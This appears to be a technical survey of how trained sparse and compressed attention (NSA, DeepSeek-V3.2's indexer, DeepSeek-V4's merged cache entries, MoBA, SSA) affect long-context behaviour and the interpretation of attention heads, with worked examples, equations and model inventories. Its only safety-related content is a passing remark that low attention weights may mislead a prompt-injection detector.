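Exact top-n selection captures as much of a head's attention as any selector can with the same number of tokens, yet it still lowers the full-attention model's score by 0.014 points. The model trained with NSA scores 0.032 points higher than full attention. Its largest gains are on questions that combine facts from several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, where it scored 0.437 against 0.350 for full attention. It did slightly worse than full attention at summarising government reports (0.307 against 0.324), the task on which SnapKV also lost most.

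Sparsity should not get credit for the whole improvement, because there is only one model of each kind and the two differ in more than which tokens they read. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis that traces NSA's advantage to its gates. The results on short tasks fit that explanation. NSA also won seven of nine general benchmarks, averaging 0.456 against 0.443, but its selected blocks alone cover any text of up to 1,024 tokens, so on many short prompts the query can read every token. Yuan and colleagues suggest that sparse training makes the model focus on the most important information, but filtering out tokens at test time could not help on those prompts, whereas gates and additional parameters would.

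The rest of this comparison relies only on the modest reading, that a model can learn to work well with selective attention from the beginning of training. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) supports this at a larger scale. Over 3 trillion training tokens, a model that attended only to selected blocks had almost the same loss as a matched full-attention model.

The savings grow with the length of the text. At 65,536 tokens, an NSA query reads about 4,096 merged entries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, or 5,632 in total. Full attention would read 65,536, or 11.6 times as many. At most 1,536 of the entries NSA reads are individual tokens, which is 2.3% of the text, and the query reads the rest of the text only in merged form.

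### The indexer in DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DSA has no merged entries and no gates. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it is the only architectural change from the company's previous model, V3.1-Terminus, which used full attention. Every layer gets an indexer, a small scoring network that picks which cached entries the main attention will read. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, the indexer computes

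$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H^I} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s\big)$$

The indexer has $H^I$ heads of its own. For each head $j$, token $t$ supplies a query $q^I_{t,j}$ and a weight $w_{t,j}$. Token $s$ supplies a single key $k^I_s$ that all the heads share. These queries and keys come from projections separate from those of the main attention (*AttentionIndex*, 2026). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

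Suppose there are two indexer heads, each with a weight of 1. The dot products are 3 and −4 for "Sally", and 1 and 1 for "smiled". ReLU changes the −4 to 0, so "Sally" scores 3 and "smiled" scores 2. Without ReLU, "Sally" would score −1 and rank below "smiled". ReLU therefore lets a token that matches one indexer head well rank high even if it matches another very badly. DeepSeek, however, says it chose ReLU for speed.

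The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the main attention runs only over those. All the attention heads in the layer attend to the same 2,048 tokens. V3.2 uses multi-head latent attention, and loading one set of its compressed vectors for all heads is much faster than loading a different set for each. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), V3.2 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads and 64 indexer heads.

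DSA is a form of query-time selection, but its indexer still compares every query with every earlier token, so the indexer's work grows with the square of the text length. Each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and works with 8-bit numbers.

### How the indexer learns what to select

DeepSeek trained the indexer to predict where the main attention would look. In the first stage, the model ran with full attention and all of its weights stayed frozen except those of the indexer. For each query, the engineers added up the attention weights of all the heads in the layer and rescaled the result so that it summed to one. With 128 heads, this gives the target

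$$p_{t,s} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{h=1}^{128} A^h_{t,s}$$

and the indexer's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^I = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. This warm-up lasted 1,000 steps and used 2.1 billion tokens.

A token that matters to only one specialised head, such as the one that finds "Sally", can still be selected after attention is averaged over 128 heads. If one head gives a token 6.25% of its attention, the token's share of the target is at least 0.0625/128, or 1/2,048. The shares sum to one, so fewer than 2,048 other tokens can have a larger share. An indexer that selected 2,048 tokens and ranked them exactly as the target does would therefore keep every token that receives at least 6.25% of any head's attention. For GLM-5, which has 64 attention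 heads per layer and also selects 2,048 tokens, the threshold is 3.1%.

Such an indexer would be guaranteed to keep "Sally" for an induction head that puts half its weight on that token, but the guarantee would not cover a head that spreads its attention thinly over 20,000 tokens. This bound assumes that the indexer matches its target exactly, which no real indexer does, so it can't be used to estimate how often the one in V3.2 makes mistakes.

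In the second stage, DeepSeek switched the selection on and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps, on 943.7 billion tokens in sequences of 128K. It trained the main model only on next-token prediction and the indexer only on its own loss, and blocked the gradients of the indexer's loss from reaching the rest of the model. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes the same procedure, says the purpose is to keep the indexer's training from disturbing the base model.

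The guarantee is weaker in this stage because the indexer's loss now covers only the tokens it has selected. If the indexer leaves out a token that some head would have used, the loss for that query does not correct the mistake. The indexer can still improve on that kind of token through other queries that select it, but consistent errors could persist.

DeepSeek also kept token selection on during post-training, when the model learned to reason, use tools and behave as an assistant. Any circuit that formed or changed then did so under sparse attention whenever the text was long enough. This matters for safety research because behaviours such as refusing a harmful request largely take shape in post-training.

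In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens trained indexers select in a 30-billion-parameter DSA model that they had converted from full attention. Neighbouring layers shared 70 to 100% of their selected tokens, so if one layer leaves out "Sally", the next probably does too. By contrast, when random eviction uses separate draws for each head, a token missing from one head often survives in another.

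Bai and colleagues use the overlap by keeping the indexer in only a quarter of the layers. The other layers reuse the selection from the nearest earlier layer that has an indexer. On a 200,000-token prompt, this cut prefill from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. The loss of quality was negligible when they chose the layers carefully, but keeping every fourth indexer regardless of its importance made the model noticeably worse.

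*DeepSeek V3 2*, a guide to running V3.2 on the open-source serving engine SGLang, already lists this reuse of indexer results across layers as a configuration option. Two companies that serve the same weights may therefore let the same head attend to different tokens.

### Short prompts never exercise the selector

A query that can read at most 2,048 positions attends to all of them regardless of the indexer's scores, so its attention is exactly full attention. For prompts shorter than 2,048 tokens, SGLang therefore skips the selection by default and uses ordinary attention.

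Past that point, the share falls quickly:

| Positions the query could read | Share that V3.2 reads |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 50% |
| 32,768 | 6.25% |
| 131,072 | 1.6% |

The limit applies to each query separately, so early tokens in a long prompt still have full attention, while later tokens attend to a shrinking fraction of the preceding text. In a prompt of 131,072 tokens, the model processes the first 2,048 with full attention, as it did before conversion.

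Most detailed studies of attention heads use prompts far shorter than this limit. Repeating one of them on V3.2 would correctly describe the deployed model at that length, even if the tool left out the selection step. But the study would provide no evidence about the indexer, because the indexer could not have affected any output.

In November 2025, DeepSeek announced that its demonstration code for V3.2-Exp, the experimental version of the model, had applied the position encoding inside the indexer in the wrong format, and warned that this could have made the model perform worse. On a 500-token prompt, the faulty and repaired indexers both keep all 500 tokens, so every attention pattern, ablation and patching result would have been the same, and none would have revealed the bug.

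Suppose a researcher finds an induction head in V3.2 with a 500-token prompt. At 100,000 tokens, the same head can copy "Sally" only if the indexer in its layer has selected that token. DeepSeek's training target gives some reason to expect the indexer to select it, since the head would put a lot of weight on "Sally" if it could attend to it. But the 500-token experiment doesn't test this, so the finding is established only for the short prompt.

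Some head behaviour might survive better in V3.2 than in a full-attention model. Suppose again that "Sally" scores 4 and every other token scores 1. With 131,071 other tokens, full attention would give "Sally" 0.015% of the weight. If the indexer selects "Sally" and 2,047 others, "Sally" gets 0.97%, about 63 times as much. Because the head attends to at most 2,048 tokens, this share would not shrink further as the text grows.

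NSA doesn't have a comparable threshold. On a 500-token prompt, its window and selected blocks cover the entire text, but the compression branch still adds its merged entries and the gates still weight the outputs of the three branches. A study of an NSA model on short prompts therefore exercises most of its unusual components, except the choice of blocks.

### Why full attention is an intervention in these models

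For longer prompts, a researcher might want to switch the selection off, because full attention is simpler to analyse and standard tools support it. V3.2 can run this way, since its main attention has the same form as before. The researcher might then naturally treat the full-attention run as the model's true computation and the sparse run as an approximation of it.

For a model trained with full attention, that view is right, and the error formula for eviction gives the size of the mistake in each head. In a model trained with selection, the relation is the other way round. The model learned to work with $o_{\text{keep}}$, what the head reads from the selected tokens, and switching to full attention adds

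$$r\,(o_{\text{evict}} - o_{\text{keep}})$$

to the head's output, where $r$ is again the missed mass. Whether the change is small depends on $r$, and sparse training does little to keep $r$ small.

Shen and colleagues explain why. Full attention makes all tokens compete, so when training raises the weight on a useful token, the weights on all the others must fall. Under selection, only the selected tokens compete. The calculus makes the point precisely. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $o$, then the gradient with respect to the score of token $j$ is

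$$A_j\; g \cdot (v_j - o)$$

For an unselected token, $A_j$ is zero, so that query contributes no gradient to the token's score. A token could have a high score and a disruptive value vector, and training would never correct this as long as the selector kept leaving the token out.

V3.2 should be less affected by this than a model trained with selection from the start. It started from the weights of V3.1-Terminus, which had learned to suppress irrelevant tokens under full attention, and its indexer learned to select the tokens that the heads already attended to most. But measurements would be needed to tell how much of that suppression remains after 943.7 billion tokens of sparse training.

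V3.1-Terminus can't serve as a neutral baseline either. The later training changed every weight matrix, so researchers who find an attention head in V3.1-Terminus need to find it again in V3.2, even though the two models have similar benchmark scores.

### Sparse-trained models run with full attention

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct tests of what happens when a model trained with sparse attention gets full attention. They trained models with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, in texts of up to 8,000 tokens. One used full attention, and another used MoBA, a 2025 method that averages the keys in each block of tokens, compares the query with these averages, and attends only to the best-matching blocks. The MoBA model could attend to 256 tokens per query. They then tested the MoBA model both with its normal selection and with full attention.

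| Test of the MoBA model | Selection, 256 tokens | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.54 | 16.68 |
| Common-sense questions | 58.7% | 58.9% |
| Hidden sentence, 4,000 tokens | 82.0% | 99.0% |
| Hidden sentence, 8,000 tokens | 27.6% | 73.2% |
| Hidden sentence, 16,000 tokens | 12.4% | 5.4% |
| Hidden sentence, 32,000 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| LongBench | 17.17 | 14.47 |

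For the last five rows, the model had received additional training on texts of 32,000 tokens.

Switching to full attention hardly affects the common-sense questions, which are mostly shorter than 1,024 tokens. On longer texts, it can help or hurt. The model finds a hidden sentence far more often at 8,000 tokens but less often at 16,000. LongBench scores fall by 16% on average, but some tasks improve. In a version of the model without the additional training, the score for summarising meetings dropped from 17.7 to 5.55, while the score for summarising government reports rose from 10.24 to 12.18. No simple correction would convert results from one mode to the other.

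At 32,000 tokens, the model trained with full attention throughout found the hidden sentence in 93.2% of cases. The MoBA model found it in 1.2% when it also used full attention, so the difference must come from the models' learned weights.

Perplexity shows the same thing more gradually. Shen and colleagues increased the number of tokens both models could attend to per query. The full-attention model's perplexity fell at every step, from 17.05 with 256 tokens to 15.13 with all of them. The MoBA model's perplexity fell to 16.36 at 512 tokens and then slowly rose, as if the additional tokens were mostly noise to it.

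They also measured what share of attention the selected blocks receive when all tokens are readable. It was 64.1% in the full-attention model but only 52.7% in the MoBA model, even though the MoBA model had read only selected blocks throughout training. If a study recorded the MoBA model's attention patterns under full attention, nearly half of the attention weight would fall on text that its heads don't read when it runs as trained.

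This figure may not apply to V3.2. The MoBA model is tiny, it trained with selection from the start, and it reads 256 tokens where V3.2 reads 2,048. Models converted from full attention seem to behave better. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes one such conversion, in which the selected blocks still held most of the attention during sparse training. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) found that attention became more concentrated after sparse fine-tuning, although in a diffusion model rather than a language model.

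Shen and colleagues computed the average divergence between the two modes' results at the final layer, which was 0.10 for the MoBA model and 0.15 for the full-attention model. By this measure, giving full attention to a sparse-trained model disturbs it less than imposing selection on a full-attention model does.

The outcome for NSA was much worse. Shen and colleagues trained an NSA model of the same size, with a window of 128 tokens, and replaced its branches with full attention one after another:

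| Compression | Selection | Window | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| as trained | as trained | as trained | 16.02 |
| as trained | full | as trained | 15.86 |
| as trained | full | full | 60.88 |
| full | full | as trained | 72.05 |
| full | full | full | 191.3 |

Giving the selection branch full attention helps slightly, probably because that branch has read blocks from all over the text in training. The keys in the window branch have only competed with those of other nearby tokens, and the compression branch has only attended to merged entries. With full attention in all three branches, the model is close to useless. Anyone who studied it with a tool that substitutes standard attention would be studying a broken model, though they would notice from the text it wrote. The problem would be harder to notice with the MoBA model, which still writes about equally well on short texts with full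 attention.

There is little published evidence on this for V3.2 itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* compares the model with its predecessor, not with the same weights running full attention on a long text. The closest evidence is in the SGLang guide, which describes a setting that raises the length below which prefill uses ordinary attention. The guide warns of a "potential minor accuracy trade-off" from raising it, but gives no measurements. If the warning is right, V3.2 resembles the MoBA model on short texts more than the NSA model. The change from switching to full attention would be too small to notice in ordinary use, and its size inside the heads is unknown.

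### Models built for both modes

Some developers train models to work with and without selection. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *InfLLM-V2* that converting a model to NSA erases some of what it had learned, because the model has to switch abruptly from one attention output to three. Their design keeps the full-attention model's single set of keys and values and drops the output of the compression branch. It applies full attention to short texts. On long texts, each query attends to the first blocks, the nearest blocks and the highest-scoring blocks in between. With selection, the model kept 98.1% of its performance on long-text tasks and 99.7% on long reasoning.

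Shen and colleagues' method, SSA, uses either full or selective attention at each training step, chosen at random. An additional loss pulls the outputs of the two modes closer together in every layer. The resulting model does well in both modes, with a perplexity of 15.28 with full attention and 15.96 with selective attention to 256 tokens per query. Its selected blocks hold 70.5% of the attention, more than in either of the other models.

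Full attention is one of the normal modes of a model like this, so a full-attention study describes something the model learned to do, but it doesn't describe how the model works with selection. After the additional training on long texts, the SSA model found a sentence hidden in 32,000 tokens in 70.6% of cases with full attention and in 3.2% with selection. A retrieval head identified in the full-attention runs would have little to retrieve in most of the runs with selection.

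A researcher can separate the effects of length and selection in V3.2 with four runs. These would use the Aunt Sally prompt on its own and with 30,000 tokens of unrelated text between the two mentions of "Aunt", each with and without selection. The two short runs should agree up to rounding, which checks that the tool works. If the head attends to "Sally" in both long runs, the short-prompt finding holds at that length. If it does so only with full attention, the indexer has excluded the token. If it does so only with selection, the head depends on the selector to remove competing tokens, and an analysis using full attention would have missed a mechanism that the deployed model uses.

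## Attention over merged tokens in DeepSeek-V4

In V3.2, a researcher can check whether the indexer kept "Sally", because "Sally" has its own cache entry. In DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, a token keeps its own entry only while it is among the latest 128. After that, attention heads can read it only through entries that merge it with its neighbours. The series consists of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Both accept up to a million tokens.

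### Four tokens to one, or 128 to one

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through most of the network. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges tokens at a rate of four to one and then selects among the merged entries:

1. For every token, the layer computes two candidate vectors of 512 numbers, $C^a$ and $C^b$, each with its own vector of merge scores.
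2. It divides the text into groups of four tokens. Entry $i$ draws on eight tokens, the four in group $i$ through $C^a$ and the four in the group before it through $C^b$.
3. In each of the 512 dimensions separately, softmax turns the eight merge scores, plus a learned bias for each position, into weights $S$ that sum to one.
4. An indexer of the same form as V3.2's scores the merged entries, and the heads read the best 512 of them in V4-Flash or the best 1,024 in V4-Pro.

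The merged entry is

$$C_i = \sum_{j \in \text{group } i} S^a_j \odot C^a_j \;+ \sum_{j \in \text{group } i-1} S^b_j \odot C^b_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors dimension by dimension. "Sally" might have a weight of 0.9 in one dimension and 0.05 in another, so no single number gives its share of the entry. Because the groups overlap, each token goes into two successive entries, in a different form each time.

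Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges 128 tokens into one entry in much the same way, but without the overlap. It has no indexer, and every query attends to all the entries.

Both kinds of layer also let each query read the latest 128 tokens unmerged. A query can't read an entry whose group is still incomplete, since that entry would contain later tokens. Without this 128-token window, as vLLM's developers point out, a token near the start of the text would have nothing to read in an HCA layer.

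V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. At 1,048,576 tokens, they compare as follows:

| V4-Pro, one layer | CSA | HCA |
|---|---|---|
| Merged entries stored | 262,144 | 8,192 |
| Merged entries read per query | 1,024 (0.39%) | 8,192 (100%) |
| Unmerged recent tokens read | 128 | 128 |
| Cache at two bytes per number | 320 MiB | 8 MiB |

An HCA layer reads about seven times as many vectors as a CSA layer, but they contain much less detail. HCA stores 512 numbers for every 128 tokens, or four numbers per token. A CSA query reads 1,024 entries, which draw on at most 8,192 tokens, less than 0.8% of the text.

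At this length, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as V3.2 and 27% as much computation per token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, cautions that these figures are for the whole model, which also changed in other ways, so they don't show how much CSA or HCA saves on its own.

### Short prompts are merged too

V4-Flash's indexer can't exclude anything until the text has more than 512 merged entries, or about 2,048 tokens. In V4-Pro, the threshold is about 4,096 tokens. Below these lengths, a query attends to every completed entry regardless of the indexer's scores, as in V3.2.

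Merging starts much earlier, since the first CSA entry is complete after four tokens. In the original prompt about Aunt Sally, the last query can attend to "Sally" both individually in the local window and inside two merged entries. A head that copies "Sally" might use any of the three or split its weight among them. HCA layers have no merged entries until a text reaches 128 tokens, so on this prompt they attend to every token individually.

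In a study with very short prompts, therefore, every head in V4 can still read the exact tokens. Prompts between about 128 and 2,048 tokens are more informative, because some tokens have left the window but the indexer does not yet exclude anything. Any difference from the short-prompt results would come from merging or prompt length, not from the indexer.

Switching to full attention is also harder in V4 than in V3.2. A researcher can turn off the selection so that every query attends to all the merged entries, but the entries stay merged. Letting queries attend to distant tokens individually would require widening the window far beyond the 128 tokens it covered in training. Shen and colleagues' small NSA model performed far worse once its window branch could attend to the whole text. V4 has a different design, so widening the window might hurt its performance less, but there is no good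 reason to assume that it would.

### What a weight on a merged entry means

An attention pattern for a CSA layer has one column for every four tokens, and each column represents an entry computed from eight tokens. If a head puts half its weight on an entry that contains both "Aunt" and "Sally", the pattern doesn't show which token the head used. This weakens the prefix-matching test for induction heads, since a head that merely attends to earlier occurrences of "Aunt" could pass it. The test for retrieval heads has a similar problem, because a head copying a four-digit number could put its largest weight on the same entry for all four digits.

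The contribution of a single token is still possible to calculate. When head $h$ reads entry $i$ from position $t$, the part of its output that comes from token $j$ is

$$A^h_{t,i}\; W_O^h\, R\, D_{ij}\, W^{KV} x_j$$

Here $W^{KV}$ is the matrix that produces the candidate vector, $D_{ij}$ multiplies each dimension by the token's merge weight and a normalising factor, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on distance. If the attention weights, merge weights and normalisation are fixed at their values from one run, the head's output is an exact sum of such terms. Attribution graphs already fix attention weights and normalisation, so they could be extended to V4 by fixing the merge weights as well. But such a graph wouldn't show why the head read that entry, or why "Sally" made up a large share of it.

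In full attention, what a head copies from "Sally" depends only on the vector at "Sally" and the fixed matrix $W_O W_V$. In V4, the matrix applied to that vector also includes $D_{ij}$, which changes with the neighbouring tokens because all eight tokens share a softmax. The same vector for "Sally" can therefore contribute different information before "smiled" than before "laughed", so an OV circuit read directly from the weights is incomplete for distant tokens.

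V4 also uses each entry as both key and value for all the heads in a layer. Each head has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so heads can still attend to different entries and write different outputs, but the QK and OV circuits both read the same 512 numbers. For an induction head, these numbers have to encode both that "Sally" comes after "Aunt", which the query matches, and that the token is "Sally", which the head copies. Editing the stored entry may therefore change both where the head attends and what it copies. To change only what it copies, the analysis code has to make separate key and value copies of the entry and edit the value.

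Keys and values share one vector in V4, so rotating its last 64 dimensions to encode position rotates the values as well as the keys. The model then rotates the head's output back by the query's position, which leaves each entry's contribution rotated according to its distance from the query. In those dimensions, the head's output therefore depends partly on how far the entries it attends to are from the query.

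Finally, V4's attention weights always sum to less than one. Each head has a learned number $z'$, and softmax includes it only in the denominator:

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(z_{t,i})}{\sum_k \exp(z_{t,k}) + \exp(z')}$$

If the exponentials of the readable entries add up to 5 and $\exp(z')$ is 45, the weights sum to 0.1. The head can therefore write very little without putting its weight on the first token. Low weight on an instruction no longer implies that the head is reading something else, because the head may be almost inactive. A prompt-injection detector that relies on this implication could be wrong. The error formula for missing tokens still works if $z'$ is treated as a token that has a value of zero and is never removed.

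### An induction head with a distant match

Suppose a text contains "Aunt" at position 101 and "Sally" at position 102, counting from zero, and the second "Aunt" is at position 1,000. The window reaches back only to position 873. By then, a CSA layer has 250 merged entries, too few for the indexer to exclude any in either model, and an HCA layer has seven.

The first half of the usual mechanism can work normally, because a previous-token head at "Sally" can read "Aunt" from the window. Such a head could plausibly be in V4-Flash's first two layers, which use only the window.

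The second half depends on merging. Positions 100 to 103 form one group, so "Aunt" and "Sally" go into the same two entries. If the text began with two more tokens, the words would fall into different groups and share only one entry. Because of the overlap, neighbouring tokens always share at least one CSA entry. HCA does separate neighbours, but only once every 128 positions.

Suppose also that the query from the second "Aunt" would score 4 against "Sally" alone and 1 against any other token. Leaving out the window, the normalisation and the term $z'$, the possibilities are:

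| How the model stores "Sally" | Weight on the entries containing it | Part of the output that comes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 1,000 separate tokens | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Two entries, equal merge weights | 1.2% | 0.15% |
| One entry made up entirely of "Sally" | 7.5% | 7.5% |

With equal merge weights, each of the two entries scores only 1.375, and "Sally" makes up an eighth of what the head reads from them. If all the weight in one entry goes to "Sally", the head finds it more easily than with full attention, because there are 249 other entries instead of 999 other tokens. But that entry contains nothing about the other seven tokens. The model must fix the merge weights by position 107, almost 900 tokens before the second "Aunt" makes "Sally" useful.

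The equations show that selection has no effect here, that the window doesn't reach "Sally", and that both words share two CSA entries. We need measurements on the trained model to determine how large the merge weights are, whether V4 has a head that completes the pattern at this distance, and whether HCA layers contribute.

The model might also complete "Aunt Sally" without the previous-token head that the textbook mechanism uses. Since one entry contains both words, some of its dimensions could store "Aunt" and others "Sally". The query would match "Aunt", and the attention head would copy "Sally". To test this, a researcher could ablate V4's previous-token heads and check whether the model still completes the name when the match is 900 tokens back.

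### Accuracy that depends on position modulo four

V4 can find details in long texts. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro in its strongest reasoning mode scores above 0.82 on a retrieval test with eight hidden items in texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and 0.59 at a million. Such averages can hide failures that depend on how a passage lines up with the groups of four tokens.

Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Periodic Weak Spots* with 128,000-token prompts, each containing about 16,000 key-value pairs. The model had to give the value for one key near the middle. They shifted the pairs by a few tokens at a time while keeping the prompt length and the position of the question fixed. Accuracy rose and fell with a period of four tokens, and in the base models it differed by up to 40.2 percentage points between the best and worst alignments. Post-training reduced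 the gaps, but they remained large.

The same thing happened on ordinary code. Zhu and colleagues had the base version of V4-Flash complete a line from V4's own inference program, where the right continuation of "FP" was "8". They varied only the number of equals signs in a decorative comment above the code. The model gave "8" a higher probability than the wrong answer, "32", at two of every four lengths, and a lower one at the other two. The probability of "8" minus that of "32" ranged from −0.79 to 0.95. DeepSeek-V3.1's base model, which doesn't merge tokens, got only 4 of 64 such inputs wrong, all by very small margins.

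To check that merging was the cause, they trained small models from scratch on the Qwen3-0.6B architecture, changing little except how the cache merges tokens. Every model with merging showed the periodic pattern, and the gap in accuracy reached 78 points, compared with at most 6.1 in models with full attention. The pattern appeared even when the model averaged the tokens in each group, so it doesn't depend on learned merge weights.

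Splitting a key and its value across two groups accounts for only part of the effect. In a model with separate groups of eight tokens, only one alignment in eight splits them, yet accuracy still varied by more than 50 points among the other seven.

In that same small model, Zhu and colleagues found heads that consistently favour certain positions in a group. Those in layer 14 favour early positions, those in layer 10 middle ones and those in layer 9 late ones. These models have separate merge weights for keys and values, and in each of the three layers the value weights peak one position after the key weights. The stored key therefore mostly describes one token and the stored value the next, which is close to what an induction head needs. Removing the heads in one of these layers reduced accuracy most for pairs at the positions that layer favours. When the researchers shifted the learned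 preferences by one to three positions in five models, the accuracy pattern largely shifted with them.

V4 can't do exactly this because it has no separate keys and values. But its merge weights vary by dimension, so it could produce a similar effect by taking some dimensions from "Aunt" and others from "Sally". Zhu and colleagues' result makes this worth testing but doesn't show that V4 does it.

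They also offer a mathematical reason for the preferences. In a simplified induction task, each head merges groups of $S$ distinct tokens before the query repeats one of them. They prove that, under their assumptions, the lowest loss comes from putting all the key weight on one position $r$ and all the value weight on $r+1$. The table above shows roughly why, since an even mixture makes every token hard to find. An optimal solution could use a different $r$ in each group, but they also prove that gradient-based training from a small random start leads each head to settle on the same position in every group. Several heads may settle on the same position, so some positions can end up with no head that stores them well.

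The theorem assumes fixed token vectors, identity matrices in place of learned ones, and no overlap between groups, so it can't explain V4's behaviour in detail. Zhu and colleagues say that their conclusions about mechanism are strongest for their own small models and that they haven't established a universal cause in large ones.

### What is known about V4's own heads

The same paper comes closest to a published head-level analysis of V4. For each layer of V4-Flash's base model, the researchers replaced the attention output at the end of the prompt with its average over other prompts, which removed whatever the layer had retrieved from that prompt. The most damaging replacements affected all four alignments, but unevenly. Replacements in a few earlier layers affected only some alignments, in a pattern that repeated every four positions.

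Removing an HCA layer made little difference in this test. This is unsurprising because each HCA entry covers about 16 random key-value pairs and would have to store all of them in 512 numbers. HCA layers may still matter on ordinary text, where an entry might usefully store the topic or language of a passage, which takes far less detail.

These interventions show that different layers matter for retrieving information at different alignments. They don't identify which heads are responsible, because the experiment removed all 64 query heads in a V4-Flash layer together. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tests DeepSeek's sparse attention behaviourally, by letting a model specify which parts of its context to read and hiding the rest, so it does not show what individual heads do. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to examine V4's individual query heads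 or trace features through its merged entries.

Activation patching experiments on DeepSeek-V4 will have to control for alignment, meaning how tokens fall into the groups that are merged. Replacing "Sally" with a name one token longer regroups every token after it. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that V4's cache entries are not independent per-token entries and that the cache is valid only for the text it was built from. For a clean comparison, the replacement name should have the same number of tokens as the original. Repeating the experiment with one, two and three extra tokens at the start would show whether the finding holds at every CSA alignment.

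*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to V4 from September 2026 that drops HCA and the overlap between groups. Of its 40 layers, the first two use only the window, the next 18 merge tokens in pairs, and the last 20 don't merge tokens, so an attention weight in those 20 refers to a single token again. But each query in these layers selects only 512 entries, so selection now begins at about 512 tokens instead of 2,048. Zhu and colleagues found the smallest gap between alignments in this model, now with a period of two tokens.

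With V4.1, the cache entries for the same text can also vary with how DeepSeek serves the model. When a request reuses a stored prompt whose window entries are no longer available, the system rebuilds them approximately from the last 128 tokens of the stored text. The entries for any new text then depend slightly on where the stored part ended. DeepSeek reports that this barely affects the quality of the answers, but a researcher who runs the whole prompt afresh won't exactly reproduce the entries computed after such a rebuild.

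## Which long-context systems run which attention

An open model's configuration file usually shows what kind of attention each layer has, so P1 is easiest to check for open models. Tan and colleagues compiled 59 releases from 14 model families, mostly from official reports, model cards and configurations, and could classify 58 of them. If grouped-query and latent attention count as full attention, their list shows a steep decline in models that use it in every layer:

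| Period | Releases classified | Full attention in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 5 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 13 |
| January to September 2026 | 27 | 5 |

Tan and colleagues picked the releases by hand and counted obscure models the same as popular ones, so the table doesn't show what share of users get full attention. They also compared eleven of the highest-scoring open models as of September 2026, and only one, K2-Horizon, uses full attention throughout.

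### Open models

The table below lists the main open long-context models of the past year. It draws on Tan and colleagues' inventory and on developers' reports, including Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). A window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, and a recurrent layer replaces the cache with a fixed-size summary. Some dates refer to a model's technical report, which can appear months after the model.

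| Model | Date | Attention | Trained or post-hoc | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Selects 2,048 tokens in every layer | Trained | DeepSeek's report |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | Merged entries plus a window | Trained | DeepSeek's report |
| GLM-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Feb–Jun 2026 | Selects 2,048 tokens | Trained | *Multi-layer Indexer* |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 34 recurrent layers, 11 that select | Trained | Tan and colleagues |
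| LongCat-2.0 | Jun 2026 | Selects tokens, always including the first and latest | Trained, with an optional post-hoc filter | *LongCat Sparse Attention* |
| MiniMax-M3 | Jun 2026 | 3 full layers, 57 that select blocks | Trained | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 2026 | 3 recurrent layers for each one that selects | Trained | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 3 recurrent layers for each full one | Trained | Tan and colleagues |
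| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 3 recurrent layers for each full one | Trained | Tan and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | Jul 2026 | 4 or 5 window layers for each full one | Trained | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2026 | 39 window layers, 13 full | Trained | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Sep 2026 | 60 window layers, 10 full | Trained | Tan and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M2 | May 2026 | Full | | Tan and colleagues |
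| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Apr 2026 | Full | | Tan and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon | Sep 2026 | Full | | Tan and colleagues |

P1 is therefore true of trained sparse attention. DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Meituan (LongCat), MiniMax and Alibaba (Qwen) have released models trained to select or merge tokens. Anyone who serves these models as designed runs something other than full attention on long texts.

The table also shows how quickly an answer can go out of date. MiniMax's first large models, in 2025, had seven recurrent layers for each layer of full attention. M2 then used full attention in every layer. M3 uses it in only three of 60 layers, and the rest select blocks as *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes. A study of attention heads in M2 would describe a design that the company has already replaced.

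### Windows and recurrent layers

A window layer restricts attention by distance alone. In Muse Glimmer, the window is 2,048 tokens, so a 500-token prompt gets full attention in all 52 layers. In a text longer than the window, only the 13 full-attention layers can attend directly to tokens outside it. Each layer has 32 query heads, so at most 416 of the model's 1,664 heads could act as retrieval heads over those distances, whatever their weights.

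Information can still travel far through the window layers. One layer can copy it forward by up to 2,047 positions, and a later layer can copy it on from there, so 39 window layers could in principle carry it almost 80,000 tokens. But each step has to preserve the information in a residual stream that also serves other purposes. A researcher who patches activations in such a model should look for relays at intermediate positions, which a full-attention model may not need.

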